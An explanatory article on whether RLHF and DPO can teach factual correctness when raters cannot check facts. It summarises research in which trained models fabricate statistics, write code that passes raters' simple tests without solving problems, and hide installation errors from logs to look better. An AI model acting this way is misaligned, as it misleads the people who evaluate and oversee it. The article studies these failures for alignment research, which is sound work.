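# Can preference training teach factual correctness when the judges cannot check the facts?

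## How preference training works and where competence enters

Preference training is a family of methods for adjusting a language model using comparisons between responses. A person or another model judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses like the preferred one. Developers apply it after pre-training, when the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler one.

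Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it, and that developers use preferences when a question has no right answer, as with two poems about a goldfish. But developers also train on comparisons of factual answers, where a right answer exists whether or not anyone in the process knows it. What such comparisons can teach about truth depends on the judge, the person or model that supplies the verdict. A human judge is called a rater, and the information about quality that the verdicts carry is called the preference signal.

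### From a comparison to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to the same prompt. The researchers split these rankings into pairs and used them to train a reward model, a second network that scores a response to a prompt with a single number. Finally, they trained the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that imitated the contractors.

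The step from pairs to numbers rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability

P(A beats B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

where x is the prompt. The same quantity equals σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. So only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

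Training infers scores from the judge's choices. For each pair in which the judge chose A, the reward model's loss is −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)). If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31. If the judge had chosen B instead, it would be 1.31. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss across pairs.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what a reward model trained on pairwise judgements converges to. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, it reproduces the share of judgements that went each way for each pair, provided that some set of scores can reproduce those shares. If none can, as when judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it converges to the closest fit that scores allow. Either way, the model is fitted to the judges' choices, and the loss has no term for whether a response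 is true. If judges prefer a false response to a true one 60% of the time, a reward model that scores the false one higher has fitted the data correctly.

Even a judge who knows the truth may not vote for it. Lambert points out that a single number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste. When their criteria conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

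### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model can be left out. Their starting point is that the RLHF objective, reward minus a penalty for drift, has a known best solution:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the reference model, meaning the language model before preference training, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that it gives to response y. The trained model's probability is π(y | x). The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets training move the model a long way. Solving for r gives β·log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for A and B, so it cancels in the gap, and the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the scores. For a pair in which the judge chose A, the DPO loss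 is

loss = −log σ( β·log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)) − β·log(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)) )

This is the reward model's loss with a new expression in place of r. Each logarithm measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of one response. If β is 1 and training has doubled A's probability but left B's unchanged, the two logarithms differ by log 2, and the predicted chance that the judge prefers A is two thirds. A DPO dataset contains prompts with their winning and losing responses, but doesn't record whether the winner was true.

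The judges' knowledge enters these formulas through c, the share of judgements that favour the true response. Suppose that exactly one of A and B is true and that they are otherwise alike. The fitted gap is then log(c / (1 − c)), and full optimization multiplies the odds of the true response against the false one by (c / (1 − c)) raised to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, it multiplies the odds by about 58 if c is 60% and divides them by about 58 if c is 40%. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so these figures are idealized, but a modest lean among judges can become a strong lean in the model, towards either the true response or the false one.

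Rafailov and colleagues motivate preference training with the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers. If the raters come from that same population and vote as they believe, however, c is 50%, the gap is zero, and training doesn't change the odds. Preference training therefore corrects the misconception only if the raters are better informed than the public.

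### Correct, grounded, faithful

People often run several properties together under words like "accurate". Factual correctness means that the claims in a response are true of the world. Groundedness means that a given source supports them. Faithfulness belongs to explanations: a faithful explanation reflects what actually led the model to its answer. (Ouyang and colleagues also set honesty apart, the match between what a model states and what it "believes", and saw no way to measure it.)

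An example adapted from Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, shows how faithfulness differs from correctness. George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1948, and it was published in 1949. Suppose someone asks a model when he wrote it and supplies a document that wrongly gives 1949.

| Answer | Explanation the model gives | Actual origin of the answer | Correct? | Grounded? | Faithful? |
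|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | "The document gives this year" | the document | no | yes | yes |
| 1948 | "The document gives this year" | pre-training | yes | no | no |
| 1948 | "I know this from elsewhere" | pre-training | yes | no | yes |

Judges also need different evidence for each property. Anyone who can read the document can judge groundedness. To judge correctness, Ma and colleagues (who call groundedness "faithfulness") needed a second annotator to look beyond the documents, using web searches, reference works and specialist databases. Judges cannot establish faithfulness by reading or searching, because the evidence for it lies in how the model arrived at the answer.

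InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 in groundedness, which a rater can check by reading the input. On tasks such as summarization, where the output should contain nothing absent from the input, its rate of invented content was 21%, against 41% for GPT-3. The evidence on factual correctness is more mixed. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but elsewhere in the same paper the researchers called the improvements small though significant, and the smallest model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its size. So preference training can probably move a model towards truth, though the comparison with GPT-3 does not separate the effect of the ranking stage from that of the earlier imitation stage.

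### Competence, noise and shared error

A judge's competence in a domain is the probability that the judge correctly decides whether a claim in that domain is true. A pharmacist might be right 95% of the time about drug interactions but no better than chance about maritime law, so an average over the two would misstate the pharmacist's competence in both.

Whether raters need competence depends on how they are used. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who supply evidence, and raters who hold a kind of authority as representatives of the public. Coyne argues that raters typically need credentials such as first-hand knowledge or expertise to supply evidence about a factual matter. A representative sample of non-experts can supply evidence about community opinion, such as what people find offensive, but it has no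 special standing on the safe dose of a drug.

Random errors vary from one rater to the next and tend to cancel as judgements accumulate, while systematic errors are shared and repeated. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes raters' choices as ranging from strong signal, where the choice reflects a stable preference, to no signal, where the rater had no preference but chose anyway. Choices made without a preference are harmless noise if they fall evenly, but if every undecided rater picks the longer response, they create a systematic error in favour of length.

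The classical result on cancelling errors is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters choose between two options, each independently right with the same probability above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 1. For example, if 101 raters each pick the true answer 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, compared with 75% for 11 such raters. At a competence of 50%, the majority is right half the time however many raters join. At 40%, as when a misconception is common, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time, and adding raters lowers that further.

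Coyne allows that this kind of reasoning may justify majority labels for objective facts. But the theorem's premises are hard to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and working conditions. Their competence also varies by type of task, and on misleading tasks they can be right less than half the time even if they do well overall.

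Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, where a popular error misleads them. Their overall competence is still 60%, but a majority of 101 raters now gets nearly every question of the first kind right and nearly every question of the second kind wrong. The majority is therefore right about 80% of the time instead of 98%, and using a thousand raters would not improve this.

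Agreement between raters does not show that their judgements are correct. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four. The models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices were used in training. This is good evidence that the reward models learned something raters have in common, but that could include shared misconceptions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already warned that an evaluation by the same pool of raters shows only that the model fits those raters, not whether their judgements capture what matters.

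### Two worlds with the same votes

A shortage of good raters is only part of the difficulty. A quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if enough of that data would determine it. If two hypotheses predict exactly the same data, no amount of it can distinguish them.

In the Bradley–Terry model, adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues note. Comparisons therefore do not identify the absolute level of a score. A judge who compares two false answers still picks a winner, and the winner's high score may mean only that it was the less bad of the two.

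Truth can be unidentifiable in the same way. Suppose one response asserts a claim, another denies it, and raters vote independently without being able to check it. In one world, the claim is true and each rater has a competence of 60%. In another, the claim is false and each rater has a competence of 40%, because most people hold the misconception. Each vote goes to the asserting response with probability 60% in both worlds, so every possible set of votes is equally likely in either one.

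Suppose a learner of any design takes in the votes and declares the claim true or false. Let q be the probability that it declares "true", allowing for chance in the votes and any randomness of its own. Since the votes have the same distribution in both worlds, q is the same in both. The learner errs with probability 1 − q in the first world, where the claim is true, and q in the second, where it is false. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more, however many votes the learner sees. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proves the general version, for any two worlds with identical data and different right answers. The paper concerns a system that must infer what a person would prefer from an archive of that person's records.

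The bound applies to the worse of the two worlds, but the two may not be equally common. A learner that trusts a large majority is almost always right in the first world and almost always wrong in the second. Trusting raters is therefore sensible if nine domains in ten resemble the first. That ratio can't be learned from the votes, so it has to come from another source, for instance from checking a sample of claims with a verifier. A verifier is a procedure that tests a claim against something other than how the response reads, such as documents, a known answer or a proof checker.

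A language model also learns from pre-training text, not only from judges' votes. If that text would have differed between the two worlds, the model's total data differ and the proof no longer applies. But preference training may not draw on that knowledge. It could instead produce an evaluator simulator, a model that has learned to say what its judge would believe.

A judge with a known competence of 40% is as useful as one with 60%, because a developer can reverse the verdicts. A judgement carries no information about truth only when the judge is equally likely to favour a claim whether it is true or false. This happens, for example, when a judge always picks the more fluent response in a domain where fluency and truth are unrelated. The remaining questions are when a judgement made without verification carries information about truth, and how a developer could tell whether it favours true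 or false claims. These questions also arise for raters who could check an answer but have too little time.

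## Human raters with too little time to check the answers

Raters who could check an answer's facts often don't, because checking takes longer than reading. A rater can see in seconds that a response refuses a request, but may need several minutes and a few searches to find a wrong date. The harm to the preference signal depends on which errors these raters miss and on how training then affects those errors.

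### What raters overlook

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much factual errors affect the overall scores people give. They collected 900 texts, mostly written by language models, responding to prompts for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself or stating something false. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important.

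The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowers the overall score. Six of the ten kinds lowered it, refusals the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did errors of groundedness, where a text misrepresents information in the request. (The other four kinds occurred in under 1% of the texts, too rarely to draw firm conclusions.) A reward model that learned from such scores would therefore penalize a refusal more than a false claim. Part of the difference may come from the labels, because uncertain labels tend to make an effect look smaller than it is. Crowdworkers agreed least about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94).

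Crowdworkers also had trouble separating truth from general quality. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a text that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these off-topic texts, even though the texts were no more likely to be false and the instructions asked for factual correctness to be judged in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of a response and let it influence every later judgement.

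A second experiment tested the effect of tone. The researchers told models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers never saw these instructions. Since a change of tone might also change how many errors a model makes, the researchers annotated 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true rates. Compared with these estimates, crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, and the gap was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers even reported more factual errors in the cautious responses than in the ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious responses. The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased.

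If most raters trust confident prose, their errors are systematic, and a majority vote won't remove them. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-motivated annotators, or combining several annotators' judgements more carefully.

Overall scores in the same data rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), so training on them could make a model more assertive. The researchers saw a hint of this in Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained with RLHF, which was more assertive than the other models at the same quality. But these models differed in much more than their use of RLHF, and the correlation does not show whether assertiveness raises scores or better responses seem more assertive.

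Better-qualified raters might catch more, but self-declared expertise guarantees little. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which tested whether people could tell if "they" refers to one person or several, crowdworkers who declared expertise in English scored 68.5%, and those who did not scored 69.0%. Local student annotators scored 80.8%. Screening does not solve the problem either. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), whose tasks included finding errors in machine-written text, checked 108 annotations by people and judged only 45.3% of them correct, even though the crowdworkers had passed a qualification task. Lay raters can also be more generous than experts. In one dataset from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers saw strong signs that a listener had understood the other person in 50% of conversations, while experts saw them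 in 20%. Judging empathy or pronouns differs from checking facts, so these results are more useful for choosing raters than for estimating how many false claims an expert would catch.

### How approval can rise without correctness

Suppose that a share p of a model's answers is correct. Raters approve correct answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability f, the false-positive rate. Their overall approval is then

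approval = p·t + (1 − p)·f

If a model is right half the time, and raters approve 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its overall approval rate is 55%. The model can raise that to 65% by being right 83% of the time, or by staying right half the time and making its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 60% of them. Training on approval favours whichever change is easier to learn.

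Approval rises more with correctness when raters check answers well. In this example, each extra point of correctness adds t − f = 0.3 points of approval. If the raters had time to check properly, with t at 95% and f at 5%, each extra point would add 0.9.

### Training against approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF produces this effect without anyone intending it. They chose two tasks with answer keys that a hurried rater could not easily reproduce.

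The first task was reading comprehension, with questions from the QuALITY dataset. Each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept that answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task was programming, with problems from the APPS benchmark. The model wrote a program for each problem, which counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests, about 34 on average.

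The starting models were versions of Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B that had learned to imitate example answers. The researchers trained them further with a common reinforcement-learning algorithm and three different rewards:

- For the *general* reward on reading questions, a reward model learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter prompts and pick the better of two models' responses.
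- For the *task-specific* reward, a reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments to reading questions. These people had worked without a time limit.
- For programming, there was no reward model. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so this rule imitated their habits. It matched raters' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as raters matched each other (0.63).

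The hurried raters therefore measured the result after training and did not supply the training signal. For reading questions, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question with access to the passage. For programming, they hired 10 students with Python experience and gave them ten minutes per program, during which they could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the starting model or the trained one. An output counted as approved if the rater was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

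Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose in all of them.

| Setting | Approval | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The researchers computed the false-positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions the model failed.

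The first two columns also allow an estimate of which outputs gained the extra approval. If correctness did not change, the share of outputs that were wrong but approved grew by half the sum of the increases in approval and error rate, and the share that were right and approved grew by half the amount by which approval's increase exceeded the error rate's. On that assumption, the wrong but approved share in programming grew by about 14 points, and the right and approved share did not change. With the task-specific reward, the wrong but approved share grew by about 11 points, and the right and approved share shrank by about 5. Raters in that setting were less accurate than chance.

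Raters used their full three minutes on reading questions for both models. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people either.

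### What the trained models did

On reading questions, both the starting and the trained models invented evidence, but the trained models' evidence was more convincing. For a question about open-access journals, the trained model defended a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason for agreeing. The starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended up supporting the other, which raters noticed. The trained model's arguments were consistent, and their logical flaws were harder to spot.

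On programming tasks, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, whereas the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. The trained model's code was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so raters relied more on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program for the same problem failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

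Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance.

A control experiment used a perfect reward, which the reading model earned only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing every test. Raters judged the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On reading questions, raters tended to answer that they were unsure, because this reward had not made the arguments more persuasive. The control is good evidence that the imperfect rewards, and not the training algorithm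 alone, made the models misleading, but it doesn't show which flaw in those rewards was responsible.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of the effect on reading questions came from mistakes in the setup. They inspected the code and reran the experiment with the general reward. During training, neither of the two reward models was given the passage, so they scored an answer and its argument from only the question and the two options. An appendix to the original paper lists the inputs without the passage, but the main text does not discuss the omission. In training, the code also cut the passage shown to the model to about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, and it classified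 86–88% as insufficient.

Without the passage, a model can do little more than guess, and a reward model can do little more than reward arguments that sound right. Chandna and colleagues found that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. This situation is closer to that of a judge who sees only part of the evidence than to that of a hurried rater, who has the passage but too little time for it.

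According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were intrinsic to the design, because real human evaluation also involves cut-off texts and limited information. Wen added that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other sources of information to make up for the missing text, and that a paper presented as a study of standard practice should have mentioned these design choices. The last point seems right. The reply is a reasonable defence of an experiment on badly informed judges, but Wen and colleagues presented their result as a consequence of ordinary RLHF.

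Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup by giving the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it went from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the passages, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return. In their summary, they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing information. This last test doesn't support going that far, because the new model or the new prompts were enough to remove the pattern. The test does show that the model needed the passages to improve.

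Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the study with human raters. A model whose accuracy rises to 72% could still argue more convincingly when it is wrong, so it remains unknown whether the repaired training would raise the false-positive rate. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, though they found problems with it. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, but dispute how informative this experiment is about standard RLHF and how large the effect would be.

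### Competence that changes during training

The programming task is the better evidence about hurried raters. Its reward imitated how raters actually checked programs, by trying a couple of simple inputs, and training produced programs that passed simple tests without solving the problem. The raters had the skills to do better, and people without a time limit had written the tests that exposed the errors. However, Wen and colleagues used a single time limit for each task, so they did not measure how many errors a longer check would have caught.

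The raters' competence also fell as the model changed. They correctly judged 68.7% of the starting model's programs, but only 54.3% of the trained model's. On reading questions with the task-specific reward, their accuracy fell from 57.1% to 41.5%, though the missing passages probably inflate that drop. Competence therefore depends on which model wrote the answers, as well as on the rater and the domain. A developer may check a sample of verdicts before training and find that raters favour true claims, but that result may not hold after training. The developer would need to repeat the check on the trained model's answers, with enough time to verify each one.

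## Raters who see only part of the evidence

More time doesn't help raters who can't see the decisive evidence. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked on video as if it were grasping it, so the raters gave positive feedback. Users of a chatbot that searches the web are in a similar position when they rate an answer without seeing the pages the chatbot read.

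*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what preference training teaches when raters see only part of the evidence. Its theorems, small worked examples and simulations with an artificial rater show that the method produces certain failures under stated conditions, but not how often those failures occur in real language models.

### What the rater judges and what training maximises

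Suppose an agent carries out a task in several steps. Let s be the full record of what happened, and G(s) its return, meaning the total reward the rater would give if they knew everything. The rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what lies behind it. B(s | o) is the probability that the rater gives to s after seeing o. The rater values the observation at its expected return:

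V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s), summed over all s

The rater tends to prefer whichever of two logs has the higher V, with the same kind of noise as in the Bradley–Terry model. Real people are less orderly than this, and Lang and colleagues call the assumption optimistic.

Standard RLHF ignores the difference between s and o and treats each choice as a verdict on what actually happened. Given unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore gives each record the value of the log it leaves behind, V(O(s)), where O(s) is the observation that s produces. Let π be the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and P(s | π) the probability that this policy leads to s. The developer wants to maximise

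J(π) = Σ P(s | π) · G(s)

but training maximises

J_obs(π) = Σ P(s | π) · V(O(s))

J measures how well the agent does on average, and J_obs measures how well it appears to do. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same choices.

### Hiding a failure

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them, and the rater reads the log. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1, installing CUDA earns 10, and a failed CUDA installation earns −5. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with a setting that discards error messages, so a failure leaves no trace in the log. The rater dislikes hidden errors, so suppose a hidden failure earns −6. Half of all attempts succeed.

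If a log shows only the drivers, either the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure, for a return of 1 − 6 = −5. A rater who considers these equally likely expects a return of −2. If the log shows an error message, the return is 1 − 5 = −4. The hidden failure therefore looks 2 points better than the reported one, although it is 1 point worse.

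| Policy after installing the drivers | True value (J) | Apparent value (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA, log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy is to try CUDA and log any errors, but training selects the policy that hides them.

A rater who suspects a hidden failure half the time is not suspicious enough to prevent this. If q is the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure, the rater values a log that mentions only the drivers at 1 − 6q. This falls below −4, the value of a reported failure, only if q is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the rater penalized hidden failures more, so that the value was 1 − 10q, the threshold would be 50%. When Lang and colleagues simulated the training with different levels of suspicion and different penalties, the agent switched policies at exactly the thresholds given by the formula.

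The rater's belief also stays fixed while the agent changes. Once the agent learns to hide errors, it never stops after the drivers, so every log that mentions only the drivers now conceals a failure. A rater who knew this would put q at 100% and would no longer favour hiding. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J if the rater knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its environment. They call this case unrealistic, but the result is still a reason to tell raters how the current model behaves, so that they don't rely on what they learned from an earlier one.

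### Paying to reveal a success

Suspicion also has drawbacks. In another example, the agent has to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves no message. A verbose setting records successes too, but it lowers the reward by 1 because the rater would rather not read the long log it produces. The formulas in the paper correspond to a reward of 1 for Python, 5 for NumPy and −1 for a failure. Again, half of all attempts succeed.

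In this example, a log that shows only Python means that the agent either stopped or installed NumPy quietly. The apparent values depend on the rater's trust, which is the probability they give to the quiet installation.

| Policy after installing Python | True value | Apparent value, 10% trust | Apparent value, 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
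| Install NumPy with the verbose log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Quiet installation is the best policy, but training doesn't select it at any level of trust, because stopping after Python always produces the flattering log, while a real attempt to install NumPy sometimes produces an error message. Below 30% trust, the agent learns to produce the verbose log to prove that it did the work, and above 30% it learns to stop after Python, because the rater credits it with NumPy anyway.

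Training can also select the wrong action in the CUDA example when success is unlikely. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a rater who is 90% sure that a log with nothing after the drivers hides a failure values that log at −4.4. Training then selects an attempt with logged errors (true value −2.5) over stopping (true value 1). When the chance of success is below one third but not zero, standard RLHF never selects stopping, however trusting or suspicious the rater is.

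### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define an error for each of these two patterns. A record's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true return, and its underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value falls short of that return. An error that doesn't apply is zero. A policy's two errors are the averages of these over everything the agent does.

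A trained policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its overestimation error is higher than the best policy's and it also appears to do better. The agent that hides CUDA errors meets this definition because it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and looks better to the rater. A trained policy shows *overjustification* if its underestimation error is lower than the best policy's but it actually does worse. The agent that uses the verbose log for a distrustful rater meets this definition because it lowers the underestimation error from 2.25 to 0 while its true value falls from 3 to 2.5. The name comes from a psychological effect in which people come to depend on outside rewards for a task. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

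The paper proves that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training selects a policy that isn't truly optimal and the truly optimal policy doesn't maximise J_obs. The proof assumes that each record always produces the same observation. The result follows from the fact that, for any policy, J_obs − J equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Moving from the truly optimal policy to the trained one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the difference grows, which means the overestimation error must rise, the underestimation error must fall, or both.

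The categories overlap, so their names are less informative than they seem. With a trusting rater, the agent that stops after installing Python counts as deceptive inflation because the rater wrongly believes it installed NumPy. It also counts as overjustification, even though it does nothing to justify its work, because the rater never underestimates it and it performs worse than the best policy.

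Suppose a correct factual answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the rater is always certain, rightly or wrongly, whether an answer is correct. The overestimation error is then the share of answers that are wrong but approved. This share grew in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues.

### What the preferences leave open

A developer who knew what raters believe might be able to undo the damage. To find out when this works, Lang and colleagues assume that the developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly. They write these beliefs as a matrix B with a row for each possible observation and a column for each possible record. Each row holds the probabilities the rater gives to the records after seeing that observation. If G is the column of the records' true returns, the rater's values are V = B · G.

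If the rater sees everything, V equals G. Enough comparisons then determine G up to a constant, which makes no difference to which policy is best. With partial evidence, the comparisons determine V up to a constant, and the developer has to work back from V to G. Take any list of numbers G′ for which B · G′ = 0. Then

B · (G + G′) = B · G

so comparisons cannot tell a rater with returns G + G′ from one with returns G. One further fact narrows the possibilities. Since a return is a sum of rewards for individual states, G′ must also be such a sum. The lists that meet both conditions make up what Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity, and the preferences determine G up to a constant exactly when only the list of zeros qualifies.

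The ambiguity can be resolved in the NumPy example. If doing nothing is worth 0, the rater's comparisons show that a failed NumPy installation without Python is worth −1, and that installing Python followed by a logged NumPy failure is worth 0. Python is therefore worth 1, and so is stopping after Python, even though the rater never sees a log that proves the agent stopped. Suppose the rater is 90% confident that a log mentioning only Python means NumPy installed quietly, and that this log has an apparent value of 5.5. Then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × x = 5.5, so a quiet success is worth x = 6 and NumPy itself is worth 6 − 1 = 5.

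In the CUDA example, the rater's choices still don't fully determine the return, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had set errors to be discarded. If the rater thinks the two cases equally likely, their choices stay the same when 100 is added to the return for success with errors discarded and subtracted from the return for success with errors logged. A developer could therefore infer a reward that strongly encourages discarding errors, even while knowing the rater's beliefs perfectly. Lang and colleagues also give a case in which some of the returns consistent with the rater's choices lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF does.

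In tests on the examples with a simulated rater, standard RLHF chose a wrong policy in all four settings. The corrected training, which accounts for the rater's beliefs, found the right policy in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes, in a CUDA setting, to luck, because their theory implies that some ambiguity remains there even after the correction. The correction therefore removes a real error, but it cannot supply information missing from the comparisons.

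### From missing access to missing competence

A rater may see all the evidence and still be unable to judge it. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, which a rater can read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct. Such a rater effectively makes the same observation whether the proof is valid or subtly broken.

The same calculation applies to factual claims. Suppose a true answer is worth 1, a false answer −1, and "I don't know" 0. A rater who knows nothing about maritime law, but assumes that confident answers are right 70% of the time, values every confident answer at 0.4. Training then favours confident answers over "I don't know", even on questions where the model is right only 30% of the time and a confident answer is actually worth −0.4 on average. This is deceptive inflation caused by the rater's lack of knowledge rather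 than by an incomplete log. An overly suspicious rater could cause overjustification, for example by teaching the model to add unnecessary quotations to correct answers.

The theorem about the two failures also covers incompetent raters, because B can be any set of probabilities. The software examples are narrower because their raters never believe anything that contradicts the log, whereas an incompetent rater can read a flawed proof and believe it valid.

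Lang and Forré replace beliefs about complete records, which they consider unrealistic for people, with beliefs about features. A feature is a property the rater cares about, such as whether a program is valid or has a security vulnerability. Each program has true features and features that the rater believes it has, and the rater scores it by adding up the rewards of the believed features. (To keep the theory simple, they mostly assume that the rater gives scores, not comparisons.)

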